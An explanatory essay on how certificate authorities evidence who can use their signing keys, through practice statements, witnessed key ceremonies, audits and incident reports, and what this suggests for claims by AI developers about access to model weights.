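# How certificate authorities prove who can use their signing keys, and what this offers for claims about access to AI model weights

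## Signing keys, certificates and model weights

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that uses digital signatures to vouch that a public key belongs to a named website or person. Web browsers rely on these signatures whenever they open an encrypted connection, so the safety of ordinary web traffic depends on a modest number of secret signing keys and on the people and machines able to use them. Outsiders cannot tell from a key's signatures who has access to it. Over several decades, CAs, browser makers and the operators of the internet's name system have therefore developed ways to give outsiders evidence about this, including published rules, witnessed ceremonies, audits and public logs.

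Developers of advanced AI models face a version of the same problem. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Governments, customers and the public have reason to ask who can access that file, but they cannot inspect the developer's data centres to find out.

### Keys and signatures

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, software runs it through a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same digest. The software then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the document.

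In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the digest 4, the owner raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone with the public key raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest. To work out the private key from the public one, an attacker has to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. This is easy for 33 but far beyond any existing computer for the numbers commonly used in practice, which have more than 600 digits.

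The checker needs only the digest, the signature and the public key. A match shows that somebody used the private key, but not who. An employee doing her job, an employee exceeding her authority and a thief with a stolen copy of the key would all produce the same signature. Most of what CAs do to reassure strangers is try to show by other means who used the key.

### Certificates and the chain from root to website

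Checking a signature helps only if the checker has the right public key, and anyone can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a bank. Certificates address this problem. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, defines a certificate as binding a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking the applicant. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires the CA to confirm that the applicant has authority over every domain name in the certificate.

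CAs arrange their own keys in a hierarchy. The root key is the private signing key at the top, and every signature below depends on it. The CA uses the root key to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, which it then uses to sign the certificates of websites. This lets the CA keep its most valuable key disconnected from any network and use it only rarely.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, set itself up this way. Aas (2015), who headed the organisation behind it, announced that staff had generated its keys that day in a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed event at which people generate or use a key. The root would stay offline. One intermediate, X1, would sign certificates in normal times, and a second, X2, belonged to the disaster-recovery site, for use only if X1 became unavailable. Browsers did not yet include the new root, so IdenTrust, an established CA, agreed to sign the same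 intermediates. Browsers would then accept Let's Encrypt's certificates while its own root was being added. An intermediate key can thus be certified by two roots, one of which belongs to a different organisation from the one that holds the key.

When a browser connects to a website, the site sends its own certificate and the intermediate's. The browser uses the public key in the intermediate's certificate to check the signature on the site's, then uses the root's public key to check the signature on the intermediate's. The checks end at the root, because its certificate carries only its own signature, which gives the browser no reason to trust it. The browser accepts the root's certificate because the browser's maker put it on its list of trusted roots.

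So anyone who can make an intermediate key sign can get a working certificate for a domain they do not own. If they can also divert a victim's traffic, they can impersonate the site. Anyone who can make the root key sign can create new intermediates at will. A CA can cancel a bad intermediate certificate, but there is no key above the root, so whoever keeps the list of trusted roots has to deal with a bad one.

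### Root programs and their lists

Few users know which CAs deserve trust, so software makers decide for them. Mozilla ships Firefox with a set of root certificates that "anchor a chain of trust" without asking the user. The team that maintains such a list is called a root program, and Google, Apple and Microsoft each run one too. According to *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs* (Wilson, 2025), Mozilla accepted 144 root CAs for websites. Unless specially restricted, each of them can vouch for any website, so a user's safety depends on the worst-run CA on the list.

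The common rules for these CAs are the Baseline Requirements, published by the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers. They first took effect in July 2012 and apply to every CA in a chain, from the root down through each subordinate. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules bind no CA until the suppliers of browsers and operating systems adopt and enforce them.

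Enforcement therefore rests with the root programs, which can stop trusting a CA. The *Chrome Root Program Policy* reserves its list for CAs that have "demonstrated why continued trust in them is justified". Google adds and removes roots at its "sole discretion", according to Chromium, and a changed list typically reaches running copies of Chrome within 24 hours, without user action. A CA removed from the major lists can sell almost nothing, because its certificates now trigger warnings.

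That threat lets root programs insist on evidence. As conditions of entry, Mozilla requires a CA to publish a practice statement (CPS) describing how it operates, undergo an audit at least once a year, and report every failure to comply. Several programs also pool what they collect in a shared database, the Common CA Database. The policy in CCADB (2026) requires CAs that want a place on a participating list to keep their entries up to date.

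### DNSSEC

The internet's other major signing key belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. DNSSEC is an extension that adds signatures to the directory, so that a resolver, the software that looks names up, can tell a genuine answer from a forged one. The directory is divided into zones, and each parent zone authenticates its children, so the root zone authenticates .com, and .com authenticates example.com. The root has no parent, as Wijayatunga (2026) pointed out in *Root Zone KSK Rollover*, so resolvers must get its public key another way, usually with their software. Resolvers worldwide rely on one key signing key (KSK) at a time. It signs a set of operational keys, which sign the root zone for three months, so people need the KSK only about four times a year, at the ceremonies listed in IANA's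 *Root KSK Ceremonies* (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the function through which the non-profit ICANN manages the root). Operators first signed the root in 2010. They changed the KSK in 2018 and again on 11 October 2026, when KSK-2024 took over, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. A resolver that checks signatures but lacks the new key can no longer look names up.

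### Holding a key and making it sign

A private key is a number, so it is easy to copy if stored in an ordinary computer file. CAs and the DNSSEC root operators therefore keep their keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that hold a private key and sign with it. An HSM is built so the key cannot leave unencrypted. Software sends it a digest, and the HSM computes the signature internally and returns it.

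Operators can still move encrypted copies of a key between devices, and need to, because otherwise the key would be lost if its device failed. The root operators generated KSK-2024 in April 2024 and imported it into further HSMs at the next ceremony, in July, according to the list kept by IANA. Dependence on hardware can also force operators to replace a key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that the root operators generated a different KSK in 2023 but had to retire it, because the HSMs protecting it had reached the end of their vendor support and the key would have stayed in use longer than they did. The operators started again with another vendor's devices.

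An HSM makes a signing key very hard to steal, but getting the HSM to sign with that key may not be hard. Suppose a CA keeps its HSM in a locked cage that two engineers can open. The CA's issuing software sends the HSM requests all day, and a clerk in the support team can approve an application with a click. The clerk can cause a signature without access to the cage, while the engineers perhaps cannot cause one without the right account. In this example, the people who can make the HSM sign are not the people who hold the key, and the first group is usually larger.

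Mozilla's rules cover both holding a key and being able to use it. They define a CA operator as the organisation in "possession or control" of a CA certificate and its keys. They also require multi-factor login for any account "capable of directly causing certificate issuance", or else technical limits that confine the account to domains approved in advance. An intruder who takes over such an account can get certificates signed without copying the key. The signing stops once the CA removes the intruder, but certificates already signed keep working until they expire or the CA cancels them. An intruder who has copied the key can keep signing after being removed, so the CA has to abandon the key.

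### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These figures are now old, but the gap between them makes weights worth stealing, because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill, but RAND thought this was harder to keep secret than the weights and could possibly be deduced from them.

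A developer that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of this works on a copy running on someone else's machines, so any protection against, say, help with a cyberattack lasts only as long as the copy stays at home. Nor can the developer call a leaked file back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and for those models the question of access falls away.)

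Weights closely resemble a root key in one respect, since both are definite objects with definite locations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which an organisation can gather and guard on secured servers, with research know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It therefore makes sense to ask who can access weights, as it does for a key, but the question hardly makes sense for an idea.

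Model weights resemble signing keys less closely once they are in use. A root key can spend most of the year in a safe, but weights are useful only when loaded on many machines, often around the clock, to answer users' requests. The weight files run to terabytes, and RAND noted that large files are easier to monitor and harder to steal. RAND also observed that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so using them can still be separated from holding them. A customer who types a question causes the model to run, much as the clerk causes the HSM to sign, and neither obtains the secret. One wrongful signature can do serious harm, while with weights the most serious worry is that someone makes a copy.

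### Four questions about a secret

An outsider who wants to rely on someone else's custody of a signing key or a set of model weights needs answers to four questions.

1. Who may use the secret?
2. Who in fact could?
3. What has anyone done with it?
4. What happens when one of these answers proves false?

Permission to use a key can easily differ from the ability to use it, as the clerk shows, and the two need different evidence. A CA's practice statement sets out who may use its keys. Evidence about who could use them comes from ceremonies, from the HSM and the safes around it, and from the auditors who inspect these. Records of past use are a third kind of evidence, since a person permitted to use a key can still misuse it. On the web, a root program can respond to a CA's false answers with distrust, an unusually firm measure in which it stops accepting the CA's certificates.

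The evidence also differs in who can check it. Anyone can read a practice statement or verify a signature, but only a witness in the room or an auditor with access can confirm that the device in the safe is the one described in the paperwork. No one, including the CA, can search everywhere for unrecorded copies of the key.

Any company might publish the sentence "Access to our model weights is strictly limited to authorised personnel." The sentence does not give the number or roles of the people who may use the weights, and "authorised" only means that they are allowed to. It also does not cover who is able to use them. A cloud administrator, a contractor who services the servers or an intruder with an engineer's password might all be able to copy the files, even if the company sincerely believes its statement. Nor can readers tell from it whether an authorised person has copied the weights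 in the past. If the statement were untrue, no outsider would be able to notice, and the company has not committed to doing anything in that case.

Root programs have become less willing to accept this sort of sentence from CAs. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) argues that trust in web certificates depends on whether Mozilla, auditors and the wider community can understand how a CA designs, runs and assesses its systems. The accompanying rules took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the summary in Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*, they require a CA's practice documents to be "explicit, bounded, auditable" and specific enough to that CA for others to judge whether it complies.

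## Writing down who may use the key

CAs meet Mozilla's demand for explicit rules in documents that follow an outline from RFC 3647, a framework issued in November 2003. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it to describe two documents, the certificate policy (CP) and the certification practice statement (CPS). A CP sets the requirements for a type of certificate and the uses it is fit for. In *DigiCert*, a discussion on Mozilla's public bug tracker, one participant explains that a CPS usually describes how a CA complies with its CP. If a CP forbids anyone to access a key alone, the CPS should explain how many people are needed, what jobs they hold and how the CA guards the room.

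Some CAs merge their CP and CPS into one document. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs Let's Encrypt, did so in May 2023 (ISRG, 2026), and the commercial CA DigiCert also publishes a combined document.

### A fixed table of contents

RFC 3647 divides the document into nine numbered parts, and parts 5 and 6 cover custody of the key. Section 5.1 covers the building and physical access. Section 5.2 covers "trusted roles", meaning jobs whose holders can affect the CA's systems, and how many people each task needs. Section 5.3 covers how the CA vets, trains and disciplines those people. Section 6.2 covers the HSM that holds the private key, the key's backups, how the key moves between devices and how staff activate it. Section 6.2.2 covers split custody, in which a set number of people from a larger group must act together to use a key.

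The shared numbering lets a reader compare section 5.2.2 of one CA's document with the same section of another's. It also makes gaps easy to see, because a CA with nothing to promise under a heading normally writes "No stipulation", as ISRG does for job rotation. The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements use the same headings but leave 6.2.2 blank, so the common rules set no number for split custody under the heading meant for it.

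The rules for certificate authorities (CAs) set some minimums. Only people in trusted roles may back up, store or recover a CA's private key, and at least two of them must do it together in a physically secured place. The hardware security module that holds the key must have passed a recognised security evaluation, such as level 3 of the American FIPS 140 standard. The CA must verify the identity and trustworthiness of every employee, agent or contractor before they start work on certificates. Signing with a root key requires only one authorised person, who must give the command deliberately, which keeps software from using the root on its own.

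### What two CAs promise

DigiCert goes beyond that minimum. Version 7.09 of its statement requires "two individuals in trusted roles" for any signature by a root, and one of the two has to give the command. If a DigiCert engineer acting alone signed with a root, the company would break its own statement but not the Baseline Requirements' rule on root signing.

ISRG is less precise about the number of people required but clearer about the scope of the rule. Physical and logical access to its CA keys both require "multiple people performing in Trusted Roles", and this applies to every copy, whether in production or in backup, on site or off. ISRG specifies "at least two" people only for certain tasks, such as generating a key or entering the areas that house the running systems. Issuing from a root requires direct action by "a person". A reader can therefore conclude that nobody should be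 able to access an ISRG key alone, but can't tell how many people are needed or how many hold the roles in total.

Other parts of ISRG's statement are more specific:

- The trusted roles include administrators, software engineers and managers, and the engineers have less access than the administrators.
- Contractors and community members can hold these roles too, after a check of their criminal and employment history.
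- All copies of the keys are in the United States, in at least two facilities.
- Nobody who can install software on the CA's systems may also be able to add code to the core software without someone else's agreement.

The last of these affects who can use the key as much as any safe does, because anyone who could change the issuing software by themselves could probably get a certificate signed.

The public has to leave it to the auditors to count the people present when ISRG opens a cage.

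### Publishing and renewing the statement

The CA/Browser Forum requires a CA to keep its CP or CPS online around the clock, to follow the RFC's structure and to describe "in detail" how it implements the current rules. The CA must update the document at least every 366 days. Even if nothing has changed, it must raise the version number and add a dated changelog entry, so readers can see when a CA has stopped maintaining the document.

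The changelog also lets outsiders follow changes to the promises. ISRG's table lists twelve versions between May 2023 and May 2026, and one of the January 2025 entries is "Update trusted roles". Let's Encrypt's *Policy and Legal Repository* keeps earlier versions with their dates, so readers can compare the text before and after that update. ISRG maintains the document in a public code repository, where readers can file objections.

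CAs also have to register their documents in the Common CA Database, so that each certificate is matched to the right set of rules. It can be hard to tell whose documents apply. In a discussion on Mozilla Bugzilla, participants had to settle whose CP and CPS the database should list for two intermediates that carry Apple's name, one under a DigiCert root and the other under a root of the CA Comodo. One of the first questions was whether Apple had "sole physical control" of the private keys. The right listing depends on who has the key, and a wrong entry would send readers to the promises of an organisation that does not have it.

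### Why the statement binds

A CA that learns it has issued a certificate in breach of the Baseline Requirements should revoke it (cancel it before it expires) within 24 hours and must do so within five days. The CA/Browser Forum sets the same deadlines for a certificate that breaches the CA's own CP or CPS. Certificates that last a week or less are exempt. A certificate that breaks either document is therefore misissued, meaning signed in breach of the rules, even if it went to the rightful owner of the domain and broke no other rule.

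For example, a CA may reuse an earlier check that an applicant controls a domain, but only for a limited time. Since 15 March 2026 the common limit has been 200 days, which DigiCert also uses. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, commits to a limit of 90 days. If both CAs issued an ordinary certificate based on a 120-day-old check, DigiCert would be within its limit, but Let's Encrypt would have misissued its certificate and would have five days to revoke it.

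A different clause enforces promises about custody. If a CA learns that the operator of an intermediate below it has not complied with the applicable CPS, it must revoke the intermediate's certificate within seven days. If one engineer had sole access to a key that the CPS places under two-person control, that would seem to count as non-compliance. The penalty is severe because every website certificate that depends on the intermediate certificate stops working.

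Some CAs also accept a contractual duty to describe their procedures accurately. Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, warranted in an earlier version of its statement, the *GTS CPS*, that it had "accurately described the procedure in this CPS" for checking applicants. It would have breached that warranty by following a different procedure, even a sound one. The warranty covered the checks on applicants, not the custody of keys.

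In August 2026 Let's Encrypt reported a fault in its own statement. Since 15 June, Google's Chrome team had required every CA in its program to state in its CP or combined CP/CPS that it follows the latest Chrome policy and the policy of the Common CA Database. A Let's Encrypt representative with the username aaron (2026) wrote in *Let's Encrypt*, an entry on Mozilla's tracker, that the organisation had noted the requirement in its public repository but still missed the date. It noticed only because its monitoring tools picked up a report of a similar lapse by Google Trust Services. It published a corrected version on 13 August, almost two months late.

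Mozilla's tracker classes this as a policy failure, not a misissuance, and it did not involve anyone's access to a key. Any reader could have found the fault, because the opening section of version 6.1 of the document, dated 12 May, commits ISRG to the Baseline Requirements but does not mention Chrome's policy. A false statement about how many people can open a safe would be much harder to catch.

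Strict enforcement gives CAs a reason to promise less. A CA that promises 90 days where the rules allow 200 creates an extra way to fail, and browsers accept its certificates just as they accept everyone else's. It is safest for a CA to promise no more than the rules demand and to use words like "multiple" and "appropriate". Some of ISRG's own revisions removed or relaxed commitments. In September 2024 it deleted statements about meaningful names, and in December it made one of its services for checking revoked certificates optional, which the common rules already allowed. Each change may have had good technical reasons, but the incentive to promise less probably explains some of the vagueness in these documents. Since July 2026, Mozilla has tried to counter that incentive by demanding specific, auditable statements.

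### What CAs keep confidential

The argument for publishing these rules is that outsiders cannot catch a CA breaking a rule they have never seen. A related principle in cryptography comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a safe that takes two people to open should remain secure even when the public knows this.

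Critics reply that a full account of who opens the safe, where and on which days would help an attacker bribe or threaten those people or break into the building. This is a fair objection to publishing names and timetables, but a much weaker one to publishing how many people are required. An attacker who learns that DigiCert requires two people for a root signature has learned mainly that corrupting one will not be enough.

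In practice, CAs publish their rules and roles but withhold most operational detail. ISRG discloses the country where it keeps its keys and the minimum number of facilities, but no street addresses. The CA/Browser Forum lets CAs keep their security and business continuity plans private as long as their auditors can see them on request. The same applies to plans for mass revocation (cancelling very many certificates at once), but since December 2025 each CA has had to state in its CPS that it has such a plan, tests it every year and learns from the results.

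A reader can learn little from that declaration. In its version, ISRG promises a "comprehensive and actionable plan for mass revocation events", annual testing and the use of "lessons learned", in almost exactly the words of the rule. A CA could publish the same text whether its plan was excellent or poor. When every organisation has to make the same statement, only an auditor can tell the organisations apart.

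Records of what staff did are also private, so the public must look elsewhere to learn what anyone has done with a key. The earlier version of Google Trust Services' CPS classed log files, other audit records and transaction records as confidential. The Baseline Requirements make CAs log key generation, backup and storage, attempts to access their systems and every entry to the facility, and show these records to the auditor.

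Documents are sometimes marked confidential only out of habit. IdenTrust (2026) labels its July practice statement for the IdenTrust Global Common service "confidential material" on the cover and forbids disclosure without its approval, but hosts the file on its own website.

### What AI developers have put in writing

AI developers have made public statements about weights too, mostly in announcements and safety policies. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, and it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI wrote in a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure that granting access to the storage for research model weights requires approval from more than one party. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead recommends a level of security for models that reach certain dangerous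 capabilities, using the scale RAND proposed in its report on model weights. This sets a target for the strength of the defences but does not identify who can access the weights.

Anthropic's commitment is the closest of these to a line in a CPS, so it is the fairest one to compare. The table shows it next to what ISRG promises for its CA keys.

| | ISRG on its CA keys | Anthropic's two-party commitment |
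|---|---|---|
| Scope | CA private keys under four named roots; every copy, in use or in backup | Model weights; which copies and training versions is left open |
| People needed | "Multiple"; at least two to generate a key | Two |
| People eligible | Not given | Not given |
| Roles | Includes administrators, engineers, managers | Not given |
| Date | Version 6.1, 12 May 2026; renewal at least yearly | May 2025; no renewal date |
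| Version history | Public, with dated changes | None for a one-off announcement |

Anthropic's wording is more precise than OpenAI's about how many people are needed, but it is probably weakest on scope. A CA key exists in a handful of devices that the CA can list, and ISRG extends its rule to all of them in one sentence. "Access to model weights" might cover an engineer who copies a file, a program that loads the model to answer customers, or both. A reader also cannot tell whether two people approve each instance of access or approved a standing permission once. OpenAI's wording is a little clearer on this point because it is about granting access, but it leaves open what one person can do after receiving it.

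The three companies' texts also have no renewal date, and the companies may have tightened or loosened their controls since writing them. A CA that drops a two-person rule has to publish the change in the next version of its CPS, but a developer can drop one and leave its old announcement online, still accurate as a record of what it did at the time. Developers also face nothing like the seven-day deadline for revoking an intermediate certificate when its operator has broken its own CPS.

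Most of what is missing from the right-hand column would be of little use to a thief. The names of the models covered, the roles that can approve access, the date of the last review and a list of past changes are roughly what ISRG already publishes about keys that protect a large share of the web. Publishing the number of eligible people is more debatable, since a large number might encourage someone looking for an insider to bribe. ISRG does not publish that number either.

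## Generating a root key in front of an auditor

A rule that two people must guard a key gives little protection if somebody copied the key before the guarding began. CAs therefore also try to show where a key came from. They write a plan for creating the key, carry it out in front of an auditor and publish the auditor's conclusion.

### Which keys need an auditor

Section 6.1.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements covers this step. This account follows version 2.2.8, in force since 16 June 2026. The CA/Browser Forum's next release, in September, was about DNSSEC.

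The CA/Browser Forum sets its strictest rules for generating root keys and the keys of intermediates that an unrelated organisation will run. The CA must write and follow a key generation script, a "documented plan of procedures". A qualified auditor must watch the whole process, or the CA must record all of it on video. The CA must also obtain an auditor's report with an opinion on whether it followed its procedure and on the controls that protected the key. For an intermediate that the CA or an affiliated company runs, the Forum only recommends the script and the witness or video, and it does not mention a report.

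The Forum doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably because some bad keys are harder to replace than others. If a CA discovers that one of its own intermediate keys is unsafe, it can revoke the intermediate's certificate and create another, though every website under it then needs a new certificate. A root has no higher certificate through which it can be revoked, and its own certificate may last up to 25 years, so a flaw at its creation could stay in browsers for a very long time. An intermediate run by another company can also be replaced, but the root's owner doesn't control the building where its key is kept. The auditor's report gives the owner some evidence about that key, which it will vouch for without ever seeing.

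The distinction does not correspond to how much harm a thief could do, since a CA uses its own intermediate keys every day to sign customers' certificates.

Some controls apply no matter who runs the key. The CA must generate it in a physically secured place, inside an HSM of the kind its practice statement describes. The staff must hold trusted roles and work under "multiple person control and split knowledge", so that no one person can generate the key alone or know everything needed to unlock it. The CA must keep its log of the key generation for at least two years after it destroys the key or the key's last CA certificate ends, whichever comes later.

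### A ceremony in Utah

Let's Encrypt published its plans for two new roots almost seven weeks before generating them on 3 September 2025. Gable (2025), in *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, posted previews of every certificate to a Mozilla discussion list and asked for criticism, including "the smallest nitpicks". One employee of another CA replied with a question about an optional field in the root certificates. Let's Encrypt also posted sample software, but its staff explained on its own forum, in *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony*, that the sample script was a demonstration and not the exact one they would run. Outsiders could therefore review the design, but only people at the ceremony could compare the real script with what the staff did.

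The accounting firm BDO attended. BDO's *Report of the Independent Accountant* and the published plan together give most of the steps:

1. Staff worked from a script dated the same day, which BDO checked against industry practice.
2. People in trusted roles generated the keys in the secured environment that Let's Encrypt's practice statement describes. BDO tested the controls over whatever could give access to the keys, including physical keys, tokens and passwords.
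3. The HSMs generated two key pairs. For Root YR, an RSA key, the device finds two large secret primes and multiplies them, and the 4,096-bit product becomes part of the public key. For Root YE, which uses elliptic curves, it picks one secret random number and calculates a public point on a curve from it.
4. Each new root signed its own certificate, valid until 2 September 2045.
5. An older root signed each new one, to bridge the time until browsers add the new roots. This is called cross-signing. The new roots then signed certificates for six intermediates.
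6. BDO listed the digest, or fingerprint, of each root certificate in its report. Root YE's begins E14FFCAD and Root YR's E57B7E6F.

BDO also tested the controls over backups but did not describe how staff made the backups. GoDaddy's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report*, on new roots for its Starfield brand, gives more detail. It lists each written procedure and the date of its last revision, including the procedures for generating the root, copying it from the working HSM to a backup HSM, and carrying files on USB sticks.

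Anyone can download Root YE's certificate, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in BDO's report. If Let's Encrypt had substituted another root after the auditors left, the two would differ. For everything else, readers have to trust the people who were present. BDO did not state how many people were there, which model of HSM they used, how many backups they made or how they sealed them.

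The report lists only the two root keys. Let's Encrypt created the six intermediates in the same ceremony, according to its *New "Y" Root and Intermediate Hierarchy*, but it runs them itself, so it needed no auditor's report for them.

### What the auditor's opinion covers

In the first of the report's two parts, the management of Let's Encrypt asserts that it followed its practice statement and its script, used people in trusted roles and kept effective controls. Josh Aas, the executive director, signed this assertion on 30 September. In the second part, BDO gives its opinion that the assertion "is fairly stated, in all material respects". BDO judged the assertion against WebTrust, a set of published criteria that accountants use to examine CAs. The professional standards call for "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty.

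Much of the text is standard. IdenTrust described its own root ceremony, which used a script dated December 2024, in almost the same sentences. Readers therefore learn little about a particular ceremony from the wording, and rely mainly on an independent firm having attended and vouched for the result.

The auditor's report is still valuable as evidence that the HSM generated the key internally, so the key started with no copies outside the device. If a CA generated a key on a laptop and then moved it into an HSM, a copy might remain on the laptop's disk, in its memory or on a backup drive, and nobody could later prove that no copy existed.

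However, a ceremony report covers only the first few events in the CA/Browser Forum's *Audit Lifecycle*, which follows a root from preparation to the destruction of its key. Bureau Veritas labelled its report on the Italian CA Actalis a "point in time" audit of one date, 28 February 2025. A ceremony can also stretch over weeks. TÜVIT's *Key Ceremony Report* (2026) on the Swiss CA SwissSign lists five events on four dates in 2022. Staff generated the root key on 19 May and issued its certificate on 8 June, and a point-in-time audit does not cover what anyone did with the key in the 20 days between.

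An auditor may also miss the creation of later copies. In 2025 the commercial CA Entrust transferred certain keys to another CA, Sectigo, by making backups, transporting them to Sectigo and destroying the remaining copies. Deloitte, Entrust's auditor, watched the destruction in Toronto on 4 September and in Ottawa on 16 September. Entrust had not engaged Deloitte to observe the backup procedures, and Deloitte did not witness the transfer. There is no suggestion that anything went wrong, but the auditor was absent when somebody could most easily have made an extra copy.

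Yearly audits are meant to cover the rest of a key's life. Mozilla proposed policy wording that would require these audits to run without gaps from the key's generation until its destruction or removal from Mozilla's list. Later audits cannot make up for a key generation ceremony that nobody watched. In one audit of Entrust, the auditors could not evaluate the company's controls over key generation because it had generated no CA keys during the period.

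The people in the room also can't see whether the HSM's random numbers are poor. If they are, the ceremony can follow the script exactly and still produce a key that an attacker can work out. ROCA, a flaw in one chip maker's software, made RSA keys generated on certified hardware far easier to break. Anyone can test a public key for known flaws like this. The Baseline Requirements make CAs run such tests on their customers' keys. At a recent CA/Browser Forum meeting, a participant suggested extending the tests to the CAs' own keys, and another member agreed to draft the text.

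### A witness or a camera

The CA/Browser Forum accepts either an auditor who watches the ceremony or a complete video of it. In the Forum's 2014 mailing-list thread *BRs, audits and historical point-in-time events*, Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro pointed out that the auditor's report is a separate duty, so a CA that films its ceremony still needs an auditor to judge it. Another participant found it hard to imagine what anyone could confirm afterwards from a script and a video, except perhaps that the CA had followed a rule such as "only three people in the room".

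That seems a little too pessimistic, since a video can also show the order of the steps and the commands on the screen. But a viewer sees only what the camera faced. An auditor in the room can ask to see the back of the HSM, read its serial number, question the operator and refuse to sign. However, a second auditor can watch the recording years later and pause it.

TÜV NORD's *Audit Attestation Kamu SM* (2025), which covers a Turkish CA's new roots, records that the auditors witnessed the ceremony in person and found no non-conformities. Under Mozilla's proposed wording, CAs applying to join its list would have to provide an "auditor-witnessed" report. This appears to allow less use of video than the Baseline Requirements do.

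### Ceremonies that went wrong

A witness does not always catch a mistake in time. IdenTrust (2024) reported on Mozilla's tracker that an operator made one on 29 April 2024 while using an existing root key to sign a new intermediate. The operator had created the intermediate in a test environment 13 days earlier, and the checking software had reported no errors. In the real ceremony, the operator typed a wrong parameter into IdenTrust's in-house program, and the root key signed a second, malformed root certificate for itself instead of certifying the intermediate. The witness noticed only after the program had created the certificate.

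The two people paused to discuss the error, and five minutes later began a second ceremony with the right parameter. IdenTrust's compliance team learned of the error an hour after that. The company disclosed the mistake on 3 May and revoked the malformed certificate on 7 May. It reported no harm, since it had never put the certificate into service.

Martijn Katerbarg pointed out on the tracker that the intermediate certificate from the second, supposedly correct attempt also contained a field that the Baseline Requirements forbid, and IdenTrust had to revoke it too. He later asked whether the operator alone had decided to carry on so quickly with a key that browsers trusted. IdenTrust first suggested reminder training for witnesses. Mathew Hodson replied that the people involved were surely trained already, and that software should repeat in the real ceremony exactly the commands that had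 passed in testing. IdenTrust eventually split its program into one for roots and one for intermediates, so that the operator chooses between them before the ceremony starts.

IdenTrust did not describe its witness as an auditor, and this was not a key generation, so the strictest rules did not apply. An auditor might easily have missed the same parameter.

The Utah ceremony also had a defect, which took eight months to discover. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that the certificates extending trust from the old roots to the new ones lacked a field limiting them to authenticating web servers. The Common CA Database had required that field since 15 June 2025, eleven weeks before the ceremony. The Baseline Requirements only recommend it when a CA cross-signs its own root, which may be why the omission went unnoticed.

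Let's Encrypt staff stopped all issuance at 18:37 UTC on 8 May 2026 and resumed at 21:03 under the old roots, according to the status notices in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). In the first notice they wrote that they had "been made aware" of a potential incident, so someone outside may have reported it. They revoked and reissued the cross-signed certificates. Websites' own certificates complied with the rules and stayed valid, but staff advised some customers to renew because their certificates might no longer link back to the older roots. Let's Encrypt (2026) also delayed moving its standard certificates to the new intermediates.

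BDO's opinion remains correct, because it concerned the generation of two key pairs, which nobody has questioned. The error was in the text of other certificates that the old roots signed. Any reader could have found it in the finished certificates, and probably in the previews, whether or not an auditor attended.

Auditors sometimes find defects in how a CA keeps track of its ceremonies. At the Romanian CA certSIGN, they confirmed that staff had generated the keys under dual control with an outside witness, but found that the CA could not guarantee "full traceability" of the use of its secrets, presumably the tokens and codes that unlock the keys. They classed this as a minor non-conformity, and certSIGN published the details after a participant in a public discussion asked for them.

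### Witnessing a wrapping key

For model weights, the closest counterpart is a wrapping key, which encrypts the weights so that reading them requires permission to use that key. An auditor could watch an HSM generate one, and a suitable checklist already exists. SSL.com, a CA that also issues certificates for signing software, lets customers choose an auditor to attest to how they made their own keys. Under its *Bring Your Own Auditor (BYOA) Guide for Private Key Generation Attestation*, the auditor must confirm in a signed letter that:

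- they were present for the entire ceremony and saw no sign of compromise;
- the HSM and its firmware were genuine and free of vulnerabilities;
- the HSM generated the key internally, and nobody imported or exported it;
- the HSM marks the key as non-extractable;
- every use of the key requires a login.

SSL.com vets the auditors and publishes a list of those it has approved. Its checklist does not depend on what the key is for, so an AI developer could adopt it almost unchanged. The developer should probably ask for stronger hardware, since SSL.com accepts level 2 of the FIPS 140-2 standard, while CAs need at least level 3 for their own keys.

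The letter would show that the wrapping key started with no copies outside the HSM, but it would not show the same about the weights. A root key is itself the secret, so the ceremony covers the secret from the moment it is created. The weights exist before the developer encrypts them with the wrapping key, and anyone who copied them before then can use them without the key.

The auditor could narrow this gap by watching staff encrypt the file and recording the file's digest, which would tie later claims to a specific set of weights. Outsiders could not check this digest as they check a root's fingerprint, because they have no copy of the weights. Only a later auditor with access to the file could check it.

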